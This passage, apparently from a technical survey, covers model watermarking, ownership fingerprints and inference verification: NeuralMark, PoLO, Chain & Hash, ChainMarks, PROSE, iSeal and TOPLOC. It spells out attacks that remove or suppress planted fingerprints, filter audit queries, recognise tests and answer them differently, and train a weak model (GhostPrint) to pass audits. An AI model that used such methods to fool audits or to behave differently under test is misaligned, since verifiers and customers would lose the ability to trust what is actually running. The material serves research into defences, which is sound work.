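| Strength of the thief's mark (λ) | Learning rate | NeuralMark bits intact | Plain watermark bits intact | Accuracy of the NeuralMark model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
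| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 53.9% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 99.6% | 73.0% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.2% | 62.1% | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50.8% | 47.3% | 75.2% |

The thief's mark was fully readable throughout, so a model can end up with two valid marks. Yao and colleagues argue that the owner still wins an ownership dispute, because the owner can produce a copy with only the original mark, while the thief can't produce one with only his. A dated commitment to the key would also settle the dispute.

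The last two rows jump from a learning rate of 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the mark is only four points above the threshold and the model has lost about two points of accuracy. At 0.1, both the mark and the model are ruined. A thief would look for a rate in between where the mark fails and the model is still worth selling, and the published results don't rule one out.

The tests leave out several other attacks. The most worrying one reorders the neurons in a layer and makes the matching change in the next layer. The model still computes the same function, but its weights have moved, so NeuralMark's filter selects the wrong ones. Yao and colleagues cite research on such structural attacks but did not try one. The owner could perhaps undo the reordering by comparing the suspect model with the original. Pruning whole neurons, which is common in practice, would also change the positions of the remaining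 weights.

They also didn't test quantization or distillation, in which the thief trains a new model on the stolen model's answers. Distillation doesn't copy any weights, so there's no reason to expect the watermark to survive it. Anyone who learns the key knows exactly which weights to change, so an owner who has to reveal it in one dispute may not be able to rely on it in the next.

### PoLO: a chain of marks through training

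A watermark in a finished model does not show who trained it. This matters to a company that pays a contractor to train a model, since the contractor could skip most of the work. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning for such cases in 2021. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

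The verifier can only require a close match because rounding and other sources of variation make training hard to repeat exactly. Other researchers found ways to exploit this tolerance, for example by fabricating checkpoints that lie between a random starting point and a stolen model. The verifier also needs to see the training data, and repeating all the steps takes about as much computation as the original training.

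Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLO*, replace the repeated training with a chain of watermarks. They divide training into stages, and the mark for each stage comes from a hash of the checkpoint before it:

hₓ = H(Wₓ₋₁, x, μ, id)

Wₓ₋₁ is the previous checkpoint, x is the stage number, μ is a random number from the verifier and id identifies the trainer. The hash determines the new watermark, the key for reading it and the positions of the weights that carry it. The trainer then trains the model with a watermark penalty like NeuralMark's until at least 99% of the bits are readable, adds random noise to some of the unmarked weights, and saves the result as the next checkpoint, which ends the stage. A stage usually takes one to three passes through the training data.

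To check stage 5, the verifier asks for checkpoints 4 and 5. It hashes checkpoint 4 to work out which mark checkpoint 5 should carry, then compares that with the mark it reads from checkpoint 5. At least 70% of the bits have to match, and the model has to reach a set accuracy on public test data. The verifier can then check as many earlier stages as it likes, working backwards. If the trainer altered checkpoint 4 afterwards, its hash would give a different mark, and only about half of the bits would match those in checkpoint 5.

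The last mark in the chain also serves as proof of ownership. If the owner sells the model, a short extra stage of fine-tuning adds a mark with the buyer's identity and keeps the earlier chain as a record.

Reading marks is much faster than repeating training:

| Model | Training | Check by repeating the training | Check with PoLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
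| VGG16 | 7.0 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.7 minutes |
| Llama 3.1-8B (brief fine-tuning) | 77 minutes | 77 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

For the image and text classifiers, PoLO's check took from 1.4% to nearly 20% of the training time, with the highest figure for short marks on AlexNet. Short marks need less training to embed, so the same run has more stages to check. Producing the proof added less than a minute for the classifiers, but training Llama took 4 to 8 minutes longer with the marks.

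PoLO's verifier works faster than one who repeats the training, but learns less. The verifier can check that each checkpoint carries the right mark and that the model performs well, but not what data the trainer used. Deng and colleagues treat the effort of embedding a mark as a measure of honest training effort. Their experiments do not test whether a dishonest contractor could start from somebody else's finished model and embed the marks by fine-tuning on a small dataset, which could take far less effort than real training.

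The privacy gain is also partial. The training data stays with the trainer, but the verifier receives two complete checkpoints, which total about 32 gigabytes in bf16 for an 8-billion-parameter model. For a valuable model, handing over the weights may be worse than handing over the data. The noise is meant to stop the verifier from reconstructing training images from the weights. On one set of small photographs, it reduced the similarity between reconstructed and real images from 0.49 to between 0.39 and 0.06, depending on the amount of noise. A formal privacy guarantee requires an optional variant that also limits how far the weights move in each stage.

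Deng and colleagues tested an attack in which thieves with all the checkpoints and the training data fine-tuned the checkpoints to replace the owner's marks with their own. The attack required 1.03 to 4.5 times the resources of honest training. The thieves' marks were usually more than 95% readable, while the owner's fell to between 63.5% and 98.5%.

In 4 of the 24 tests, the attack reduced the match with the owner's mark below the 70% that PoLO requires, so the owner would have failed to prove ownership. The model lost at most about one point of accuracy. The threshold seems too strict. The lowest match, 63.5% on a 512-bit mark, would happen by chance only about once in a billion tries, so a lower threshold could have upheld all four claims without much risk of accepting false ones. Even so, these four attacks took 1.7 to 2.7 times the resources needed to train the model honestly, so a thief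 with the data would do better to train his own.

This economic argument fails if the thief only wants to remove the owner's mark. Deng and colleagues exclude that case by assuming a marketplace that refuses to list models without a valid mark. That is a strong assumption, since a thief who runs the model on his own servers doesn't need to list it. They also set aside structural attacks, arguing that a verifier can put the network back into a standard form.

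### Fingerprints that leave the model unchanged

An owner can't add a watermark to a model after releasing it. Two recent methods compare models without any preparation during training.

The first is perceptual hashing, which search engines have long used to find altered copies of images. Like a locality-sensitive hash, a perceptual hash gives similar inputs similar codes. In 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues applied it to both the weights and the structure of image classifiers in *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*. They turn a classifier's layers into a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and use one neural network to summarize the graph and another to summarize the weights. They then merge the summaries into a 100-bit code. They train the system to give altered copies of a model nearly the same code as the original, and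 unrelated models very different ones.

At the strictest threshold Liu and colleagues tested, the method recognized every fine-tuned or pruned copy and wrongly flagged 2.7% of unrelated pairs. An earlier method that looked only at weights wrongly flagged 9.5%. Detection fell to 60% when they added strong random noise to half the weights.

A false positive rate of 2.7% is too high for proof, since a search through 100,000 unrelated models would turn up about 2,700 false matches. The method is better suited to narrowing down a large collection before a more careful comparison, and so far it works only for image models.

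Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, describe a fingerprint for language models. They run a model on 200 secret texts and record the activations of the last token after every layer. Each layer changes this list of numbers, and the series of changes is the model's computational trajectory. For each layer, they compute three values:

- **ρ** is the size of the layer's change, divided by the size of the list before it.
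- **δ** is the difference between this ρ and the previous layer's.
- **e** is the distance between the current list and the one that entered the first layer.

Suppose the list is (3, 4) at the start, (6, 8) after the first layer and (6, 3) after the second. The second layer made a change of length 5 to a list of length 10, so ρ is 0.5. The first layer's ρ was 1, so δ is −0.5, and e is the distance from (3, 4) to (6, 3), about 3.2. If a thief swaps the two positions throughout the model, all the lengths stay the same, so the three values do too. The reordering that would disrupt NeuralMark therefore has almost no effect on this fingerprint.

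Tang and colleagues then subtract each layer's average over the 200 texts, leaving only the differences between texts, and rescale the values. The similarity of two models is the average cosine similarity of their values, which ranges from −1 to 1. They treat two models as related if this average is at least 0.5. The fingerprint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 75 kilobytes.

In a comparison of 56 models from seven families, this rule correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Related pairs averaged 0.89 and unrelated pairs 0.25. Three earlier methods that compare the activations themselves gave unrelated pairs averages of 0.69 to 0.75 and, at the same threshold, flagged 71 to 100% of them as related. A higher threshold would have helped some of these methods. Models trained on similar text seem to develop similar activations even without copying. Seven families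 is a small sample, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how rare false matches would be among thousands of models.

The fingerprint survived large changes. A version of Llama-2-7b trained on 700 billion more tokens scored 0.9995 against the original, while an earlier weight-based method gave the same pair 0.02. Copies pruned to 1.3 billion parameters scored about 0.88, and quantized models scored between 0.83 and 0.92 against their originals. But the score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the copy. To prove that, the owner needs dated evidence, such as a commitment to the fingerprint made before the theft.

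Tang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the fingerprint works and trains the model to evade it. The attacker did not have the owner's secret texts, so he chose 200 of his own from a different dataset. He then fine-tuned two models with the loss

L = L_task + λ · S

where S is the similarity to the original model on his own texts. On those texts, the similarity quickly fell towards −1. On the owner's, it stayed above 0.5 for all 1,000 training steps. Increasing λ from 5 to 10 barely reduced it further for the larger model and did much more damage to the model's performance.

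The protection therefore depends on keeping the texts secret. Tang and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work. An obvious one would use thousands of varied texts instead of 200 from a single source. An owner who has to reveal the texts in a dispute can replace them, because the original model will produce a fingerprint from any new set.

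## Secret questions with hash-chosen answers: Chain and Hash

A verifier needs the suspect model's weights to check for a weight watermark such as NeuralMark's, but a thief who sells access over the internet never shows them. The owner can only ask the model questions, so any proof has to come from its replies.

The usual approach is to train the model, before its release, to give an odd answer to a secret question that no ordinary customer would ask. The owner later asks a suspect model the question and checks for that answer. A fraudster can imitate this test by asking somebody else's model a few strange questions, writing down the replies, and claiming that he trained the model to give them.

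In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) use a hash to select the answers, so the claimant cannot choose them. They call this planted watermark a fingerprint.

### How the hash picks the answers

The owner writes ten secret questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure", "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ, the owner computes

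Hᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ, Q, R)

where Q is the whole set of questions and R is the list of answers. The last byte of Hᵢ is a number from 0 to 255, and the answer with that number goes with the question. Suppose one question is "Which stamps do lighthouse keepers on Jupiter collect?" and its hash ends in 11010110, which is 214 in decimal. If answer 214 is "Without a doubt", that is what the model has to learn to say. Every hash covers the full set of questions, so adding a comma to one of them reshuffles the answers to all ten.

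The questions can be random or natural. A random question is a string of ten tokens drawn from the model's vocabulary. The model memorizes it easily, but a thief can recognize it as gibberish. A natural question makes sense, but users are very unlikely to ask it.

The owner then fine-tunes the model with the loss

L = L_fp + λ · L_KL

L_fp is small when the model gives the planted answers a high probability. L_KL measures how far the model's replies to other questions drift from those of the original model. The weight λ balances the two, and Russinovich and colleagues set it to 1. The other questions include some that resemble the secret ones, so the model learns to answer an ordinary question about Jupiter as it normally would.

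A thief will probably put his own system prompt (standing instructions) before every question, so the training data combines each secret question with many different system prompts and adds a few random tokens before and after the question. Training stops when the model assigns every planted answer a probability of at least 90%.

### What a false owner can still try

A claimant must present the questions, the answer list and the hash function so that anyone can recompute which answer belongs to which question. The chance that all ten hash-chosen answers match an unmarked model's outputs is at most 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴.

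This bound is less reassuring than it looks, because a claim needs only two correct answers. A fraudster could ask the victim's model nine questions and put the opening of each reply on his answer list. He could then repeatedly reword a tenth question, without ever asking it, to change the answers the hash assigns to the other nine. Each assigned answer has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the model's reply, so he can expect two matches after about 1,850 rewordings, which takes a computer less than a second.

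Russinovich and colleagues settle disputes by asking who can show valid answers on the earliest public version of the model. This fraudster can get around that test by running his search on the earliest version. A commitment to the questions and answers dated before the model's release stops him, because he can't search a model he doesn't have.

He might still commit early to pairs that fit almost any model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) points out that two older schemes for image classifiers let a fraudster register ordinary images with their correct labels, which every good classifier will match. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a more general version, in which a dishonest developer registers test inputs that also work on independently trained models. For a chatbot, he could take questions that nearly every model answers with "Yes" and reword them until the hash picks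 "Yes" for two of them. A verifier can catch this by asking unrelated models the same questions. Requiring more matches also helps, because each extra match makes the search at least a hundred times longer.

### Two hits out of ten

The owner wins if at least two of the ten replies begin with the right answer. If each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

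P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no hit and of exactly one hit. For a marked model, Russinovich and colleagues take p to be 0.9, at which the test fails about once in 110 million tries. For an unmarked model they take 0.001, which gives about 4.5 false claims in 100,000 tries. They chose a value below 1/256 because a model can reply with anything, including words not on the list. In the four models they measured before marking, the average probability of the right answer was below 0.0005.

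An attack can lower p without reducing it to zero. When Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o reword every reply, only 2 of the 10 planted answers survived. They count this as a successful claim, though it barely succeeded. At a hit rate of 0.2, the formula gives a detection rate of 62%, so the owner would fail about four such tests in ten.

The owner can recover much of the loss by planting more questions:

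| Rule | Detection at a hit rate of 0.2 | False claims per 100,000 at a chance rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 10 | 62% | 4.5 |
| At least 2 of 30 | 99% | 43 |
| At least 3 of 30 | 96% | 0.4 |

The last rule is better than the first in both respects. Planting many questions seems practical, since Russinovich and colleagues trained a model on 100 of them without a significant loss of ability.

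### How well the answers survive

In four models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, the planted answers had an average probability of 94 to 100% after training. The three chat models' scores on six standard benchmarks changed by about 3% at most. The fourth model, a version of Llama 3 without chat training, lost 6% on school mathematics when marked with natural questions. Marking took 8 minutes to 10 hours on eight GPUs, and the time varied widely even between runs on the same model.

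Russinovich and colleagues tested seven system prompts, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate and one that told it to refuse any question not about the weather. These two made the test fail on every model trained without varied prompts. When the training data included varied prompts, random questions kept a strength above 99%, and natural ones averaged 83%.

Quantizing the weights to 8 bits lowered the strength by less than 0.5 percentage points in most models and by less than 2.5 points in all of them.

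**Fine-tuning** gives more varied results. The table shows how many rounds of questioning the owner needs for a 99% chance of two different hits, from the easiest to the hardest system prompt. Alpaca is a set of general instructions, and ChatDoc is a set of medical conversations.

| Model and further training | Random questions | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 1–2 | 1–270 |
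| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca and then ChatDoc | 2–6 | 3–35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ChatDoc | 1–25 | 1–2 |

In the last row, random questions are less robust, contrary to what Russinovich and colleagues conclude. Repeated rounds also weaken the proof, because an innocent model gets more chances to hit by accident. If its chance rate were 0.001 per reply, it would hit on at least two different questions in 270 rounds about 72% of the time. The figure of 4.5 false claims in 100,000 applies to a single round.

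Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar results in an outside test, described in *The Shape of Ownership*. They planted ten Chain & Hash questions in three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. On all three, the mark survived new system prompts, 4-bit quantization, the removal of half the weights and the rewording of questions. Translating the replies into French and back defeated it on one model. On that model, further training on Alpaca or another set of general instructions also erased the mark, but training on mathematics or French conversations did not. The mark did not pass to a new model trained on the marked model's replies, which is unsurprising because a thief who copies a model this way has no reason to ask the secret questions.

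### ChainMarks: a chain of trigger images

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, use a hash to generate the questions instead of the answers. Their method marks image classifiers, so the questions are images. The owner picks a secret key K and applies a hash function F again and again, and each output fills one image with what looks like random noise:

B_L = F(K), then Bᵢ₋₁ = F(Bᵢ) down to B₁

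The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number in a base equal to the number of classes. For a classifier with eight classes, a signature of 156 becomes 234 in base 8, so three successive images get the labels 2, 3 and 4. The owner trains the classifier on these images along with its normal data.

A forger can't use the usual method of adjusting a picture's pixels until the model returns the label he wants, because changing one image in a chain changes all the later ones in a way he can't steer. He can only guess keys. Since he can guess a great many, chance matches have to be extremely rare. Their probability is hard to calculate because a classifier may put most noise images into a few classes. Choi and colleagues feed the suspect model random images to estimate how often it picks each class, then set the required number of matches accordingly.

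The chain also lets an owner reveal the evidence in stages, showing B₁ in one dispute and keeping B₂ for the next, because computing B₂ from B₁ would require reversing the hash. With Chain & Hash, the owner has to reveal all ten questions at once, because every answer depends on the whole set.

In tests on small photographs, ChainMarks survived 16 removal attacks better than four earlier methods. But its noise images look nothing like a customer's photographs, so a thief who screens incoming images could presumably refuse them.

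### Filtering the questions and suppressing the answers

A thief who runs the stolen model controls all its inputs and outputs, and he doesn't need to remove the mark if he can hide it from the owner. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten query-based schemes as such a thief would, assuming that he knows the method but not the secret questions and has no other model as good as the stolen one.

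Some schemes use questions that look like gibberish. A thief can filter these out by using a small language model to measure how improbable each input is and refusing to answer anything too improbable. On three such schemes, this filter blocked nearly all test questions and almost no real users. Nasery and colleagues tested Chain & Hash with natural questions, which do not have this weakness. The random version of Chain & Hash probably does, although Russinovich and colleagues argue that general chatbots have to accept odd inputs such as web addresses and encoded data.

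A thief can suppress the planted answers even when the questions are natural. A model gives memorized replies with unusually high confidence, so the thief can watch for this and block the most likely word and its close variants. With 128 planted questions, this attack suppressed every Chain & Hash answer when the verifier required the reply to begin with the answer. When the verifier accepted the answer anywhere in the reply, the attack still suppressed 95% of the answers and reduced the model's benchmark performance by less than 6%.

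The remaining 5% can still add up to several hits if the owner asks enough questions. With ten questions, the owner would get at least two hits only about 9% of the time, but with 128 the owner can expect about six. How much six hits prove depends on how often an unrelated model would use the same common words somewhere in a reply. Training the answers in less firmly would make them harder to spot, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase them more easily.

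A thief with several models can use a stronger attack. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, ran each marked model together with two others. At every step, each model proposes its 20 most likely next tokens, and the group normally keeps only tokens proposed by at least two models. A planted answer usually drops out because only one model has learned it. In a second version, each model writes a full reply and the group votes for the most natural one.

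In tests on six marked models, both versions suppressed all the Chain & Hash answers, while fine-tuning on general instructions removed none. The groups almost always did at least as well on ordinary tasks as the marked model alone, but each group requires running three models instead of one. All the models in these tests were of similar size, and a thief who steals a leading model may not have two others that perform comparably.

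### Imitating a stronger model

Dishonest providers, by contrast, want to pass a test while running the wrong model. Customers usually can't plant questions in a provider's model, so they rely on how it normally responds. For example, the auditing tool LLMmap classifies a model's replies to a few revealing questions, while Model Equality Testing compares the statistics of many replies with those of the genuine model.

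*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes GhostPrint, an attack that trains a cheap, weak model to pass such audits. The provider knows what kinds of questions the auditor asks, but not the exact ones. It collects the strong model's replies to similar questions and fine-tunes a small add-on that makes the weak model imitate them. It then builds its own copy of the auditor's test, has the weak model write several replies to each question, and trains it further on the most convincing ones.

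The table shows how often each model passed as the strong one.

| Weak model posing as strong model | LLMmap, before and after | Model Equality Testing, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 3.8B as Phi-3 14B | 6% → 80% | 43% → 60% |

The real Gemma 7B passed LLMmap 92% of the time, slightly less often than its imitator. The imitators did not become more capable. On a broad knowledge test, the small Gemma model scored 38% both before and after the attack, while the large one scored 59%.

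Imitating a model from another family was much harder on LLMmap, with success rates of 0 and 6%. A third audit, which looks for stylistic habits in long replies, was easier to fool across families, with success rates above 95%. These results come from small models, and the attacker has to know how the auditor works. Hash-chosen answers should resist this kind of imitation as long as the questions stay secret, because a provider can't imitate replies it has never seen. A customer who wants to check each answer needs evidence from the run itself, such as TOPLOC's.

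### Why sensitive test queries are easy to recognize

A provider that can recognize an audit can answer the auditor's questions with the genuine model and everyone else's with a cheaper one, so the cheaper model doesn't need to imitate the genuine one. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the queries designed to make audits efficient are also easier to recognize.

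They studied image classifiers that an owner hands to a hosting company. To find out whether the company has altered the model, the owner sends it images and compares the labels with those of the original. Most alterations change few labels, so researchers have developed ways to make sensitive images, whose labels change easily. (Ownership questions have the opposite purpose, since their answers should survive alterations.)

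Let Δ be the difference between how often sensitive images and ordinary images change labels when someone alters the model. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of image, of at least

(1 + Δ) / 2

The proof describes a simple detector in which the company runs each incoming image through the model and an altered copy, and treats the image as a test if the labels differ. With one method, the labels differed for 49.4% of the sensitive images and 7.1% of ordinary ones. The detector would therefore catch 49.4% of the tests and correctly pass 92.9% of the ordinary images, for a balanced accuracy of about 71%.

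Detectors that look at the model's internal values did far better. For five methods of making sensitive images, they reached an average AUC of at least 0.989 when the company knew which method the owner used. To see ten changed labels, an owner needs about 20 images on average with the most sensitive method, or 143 ordinary images. If the company uses the original model to answer the images it recognizes, the owner needs between 1,651 and more than 450,000 images, depending on the method, so ordinary images become the better choice.

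Sensitivity explains only part of this. The images from one method were hardly more sensitive than ordinary ones, yet the detectors recognized nearly all of them, apparently because the method leaves other traces. Detectors were also less reliable when the company had trained them on a different method. The owner needed 44 images in the best case. Hoque and colleagues then designed images that are harder to recognize, but these were barely more sensitive than ordinary ones, and the owner needed 140 of them.

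The theorem does not cover ownership questions for language models, but similar reasoning applies. A marked model and an unmarked one answer a secret question differently, and a thief who has both can look for the difference, as in Fu and colleagues' attack.

### Marks that are harder to filter or unlearn

Nasery and colleagues recommend test questions that look like normal ones, replies that are not suspiciously confident, and checks that do not require an exact answer. They also advise making the planted pairs independent, so that finding one does not help a thief find the others.

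Sun and colleagues' method, PROSE, follows much of this advice. The owner chooses a subject, such as school mathematics, and trains the model to end its replies on that subject with sentences of a certain structure, for example "The result comes to 42 after the values are added." The owner later asks 100 ordinary mathematics questions and claims ownership of the model if at least 22 replies have one of four secret structures. The threshold is cautious, since three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 replies each.

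PROSE passed all 57 tests on three marked models, including the French translation that defeated Chain & Hash on one of them. It also survived all four kinds of further training. A new model trained on 1,000 of the marked model's replies inherited the habit even when only 50 were about mathematics. Sun and colleagues did not test PROSE against a thief who has worked out the secret structures, and such a thief could rewrite the last sentence of each reply.

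Another weakness of planted questions is that the owner must show the other side at least one question and its answer in court. The thief can then train the model to forget that answer or share the pair with other thieves. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the secret outside the model. A registration authority uses a secret key to derive an encoder, a small network that scrambles text, and the owner trains the model to unscramble the encoder's output. A judge can use a fresh text for every dispute, so forgetting an old one does not help the thief. The model's replies include an error-correcting code, and the judge accepts a close match, so small changes to the output do not defeat the test.

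Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal identified all 12 models they marked, despite more than ten kinds of attack. iSeal still sends the suspect model scrambled inputs, which a thief could presumably filter out. It also requires a registration authority that everyone trusts.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, use ordinary questions instead of planted ones. They put these questions to the suspect model, then measure the probability that the owner's model and three unrelated models assign to each token of its replies. If the replies fit the owner's model much better than the others, the suspect is probably a copy. These probabilities are more stable than the wording of the replies, which changes each time a model samples its tokens at random, and a thief has no special question to filter.

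The test covered copies that people had fine-tuned, merged with other models, quantized or given new instructions. At a false positive rate of 3%, it identified 87 to 100% of the copies for five models, but only 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. That rate is hundreds of times higher than Chain & Hash's calculated risk of a false claim in a single round, so a match is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof.

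## Noise-tolerant hashes of activations: TOPLOC

Test questions show how a provider behaves while being tested, but checking ordinary answers requires evidence from the runs that produced them. Although activations can provide that evidence, rounding noise changes them slightly from machine to machine, so exact hashes of them don't match. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) addresses this by using only the activations that noise affects least.

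For every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them in a 258-byte fingerprint. A verifier with the same model runs the prompt and answer through it, then checks whether the largest activations are in the same places and have nearly the same values.

### Why large activations are stable

An activation is a sum of many positive and negative terms. Its rounding noise depends much more on the size of those terms and of the running totals than on the size of the final sum. A sum close to zero often results from large terms cancelling out, so it can have as much noise as a sum of 20.

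Suppose the noise is about 0.01 in both cases. Near 20, bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding usually removes the noise and at worst moves the stored value by one step. Near 0.02, the steps are only about 0.00012 wide. The same noise can turn 0.02 into 0.03, about 80 steps away, or into 0.01, which has a different exponent.

The positions of the largest activations are stable too. An activation far above the cut-off stays in the top 128 even if its value shifts a little, and only those near the cut-off are likely to drop out. A different model or prompt has a much bigger effect, because the last layer depends on everything before it.

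### How to pack 128 activations into 258 bytes

In Llama 3.1-8B, 32 tokens have 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 last-layer activations, and the provider keeps about one in a thousand. The simplest fingerprint would list the position and value of each. TOPLOC needs only about half the space, because it encodes both in a polynomial:

1. **Shorten the positions.** A position up to 131,071 takes 17 bits, but the polynomial works with 16-bit numbers. The provider therefore divides each position by a modulus m and keeps the remainder. It tries different values of m until all 128 remainders are different.
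2. **Fit the polynomial.** The provider reads the 16 bits of each activation as a whole number, then finds the polynomial that gives this number at the activation's remainder. Two points determine a straight line, and in the same way 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients.
3. **Save the result.** The fingerprint consists of m and the coefficients. The arithmetic is modulo a prime slightly below 65,536, so every coefficient fits into two bytes.

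Finding a modulus is usually quick. If the positions were scattered at random, about 94% of the moduli just below 65,536 would work. The number 65,536 itself is a poor choice for this model because it equals 16 × 4,096. If the same entry is large for two tokens 16 places apart, both positions leave the same remainder.

A toy version keeps three activations instead of 128. They are at positions 5, 12 and 20, and their bits, read as whole numbers, are 3, 7 and 2. A modulus of 8 fails because 12 and 20 both leave 4. A modulus of 11 leaves 5, 1 and 9, which are all different. The polynomial therefore has to give 3 at x = 5, 7 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 9. Modulo 13, the one that does is

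P(x) = 7x² + 9x + 4

At x = 5, for example, the polynomial gives 175 + 45 + 4 = 224. Since 224 = 17 × 13 + 3, the remainder is 3. The provider saves the modulus 11 and the coefficients 7, 9 and 4.

The full-size version saves a great deal of storage compared with the raw activations:

Raw activations: 32 tokens × 4,096 activations × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes

TOPLOC: 128 coefficients × 2 bytes + 2 bytes for the modulus = 258 bytes

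That is about 1,000 times less. The reduction is greater for wider models, because the fingerprint stays the same size. On Llama 3.1-70B, the 6.7 terabytes of activations mentioned earlier shrink to about 3.3 gigabytes of fingerprints.

### How the verifier compares the runs

The verifier feeds the prompt and answer through the model in one parallel pass and finds its own 128 largest activations for each group of 32 tokens. It divides their positions by the provider's modulus and evaluates the provider's polynomial at the remainders. If the positions match, the polynomial returns the provider's values.

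In the toy case, a verifier whose largest activations are also at positions 5, 12 and 20 gets back 3, 7 and 2. If the third one is instead at position 18, the position's remainder is 7, and P(7) = 410, which leaves 7 modulo 13. This result is unrelated to the provider's third activation. The provider never has to send the positions, because a verifier who uses a wrong position gets what amounts to a random number.

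The verifier then compares each recovered value with its own. It counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents agree, calculates the mean and median distance between the mantissas. The run fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mean or median exceeds its limit. The open-source Python package on PyPI returns the count, mean and median for each fingerprint.

For example, the neighbouring bf16 values 20 and 20.125 have the same exponent, and their mantissas differ by 1. 15.9375 and 16 are also neighbours, but their exponents differ because 16 is a power of two. Exponent changes like this, and activations that drop out of the top 128, cause some mismatches even between honest runs.

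A random 16-bit number has about a 1 in 256 chance of having the right exponent, so if none of the provider's positions matched, the verifier would expect about 127.5 exponent mismatches out of 128.

### What "100% accuracy" covers

Ong and colleagues tested three main models on prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They varied the GPUs, the kernels and how several GPUs shared the work, so that the check often ran under different conditions from the original run.

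| Run | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Right model and prompt, different hardware or software | At most 28 |
| *Limit for passing* | *38* |
| Right model, altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | About 125 |

The figure for other models is close to what random numbers would give. Altered prompts are harder to detect because the model and the answer are the same. Even so, the closest case was well over the limit.

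Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, meaning that in their experiments no honest run failed and no altered run passed. The altered runs used a different model, prompt or precision (bf16 instead of 32-bit arithmetic). The result is strong evidence that these changes are much larger than ordinary rounding noise. It is weaker evidence that TOPLOC would catch smaller changes, or changes that a provider designs to escape detection.

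### Changes that TOPLOC can miss

Any method that tolerates noise will also tolerate changes that look like noise. Ong and colleagues caution that 8-bit inference and slightly fine-tuned models may be hard to distinguish from the bf16 original. The 8-bit case matters more in practice because quantization is one of the easiest ways for a provider to save money.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) write in *INTELLECT-2* that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it does not. Their own method, DiFR, detects quantization better with fingerprints of the same size. They blame TOPLOC's use of a single limit for all models, which is plausible because a limit loose enough for the noisiest model leaves room for cheating on a less noisy one. A separate limit for each model might catch more cheating.

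TOPLOC checks only the last layer, so a provider might also skip some earlier layers and train a small network to approximate the final values. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 83% for TOPLOC in tests that included attacks designed to leave the last layer almost unchanged, such as swapping a few words in the prompt.

Customers can cheat too. A customer who wants a refund could search for prompts on which the activations are unusually unstable, so that an honest provider fails the check. Ong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. A provider could defend itself by asking for a second replay on the type of hardware it uses, though this would add to the cost of every dispute.

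TOPLOC's most serious gap is that it cannot detect the forgery described earlier, in which a cheaper model writes the answer and the advertised model only processes it. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes that verifiers use the recomputed activations to predict each token and compare it with the one in the answer. This works best when sampling is deterministic, because with ordinary random sampling an honest answer often contains tokens other than the most likely one.

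TOPLOC also discards information that a verifier might want. It is built to ignore rounding errors, which differ slightly between an A100 and an H100. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such errors to identify the serving software, attention kernel and type of hardware. The method needs only specially written prompts and the model's replies.

### Checking the work of strangers

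Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on GPUs belonging to people around the world. TOPLOC's main use so far has been in the company's own projects.

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in May 2025. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and Prime Intellect let anyone with a suitable GPU contribute. A contributor could save computation by running a smaller model, and its worse attempts would then enter the training data.

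Each contributor therefore had to send TOPLOC fingerprints along with the attempts. The contributor's software built the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU generated the next tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted validators replayed the attempts. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), attempts that passed went to the trainer, and contributors whose attempts failed were removed from the pool.

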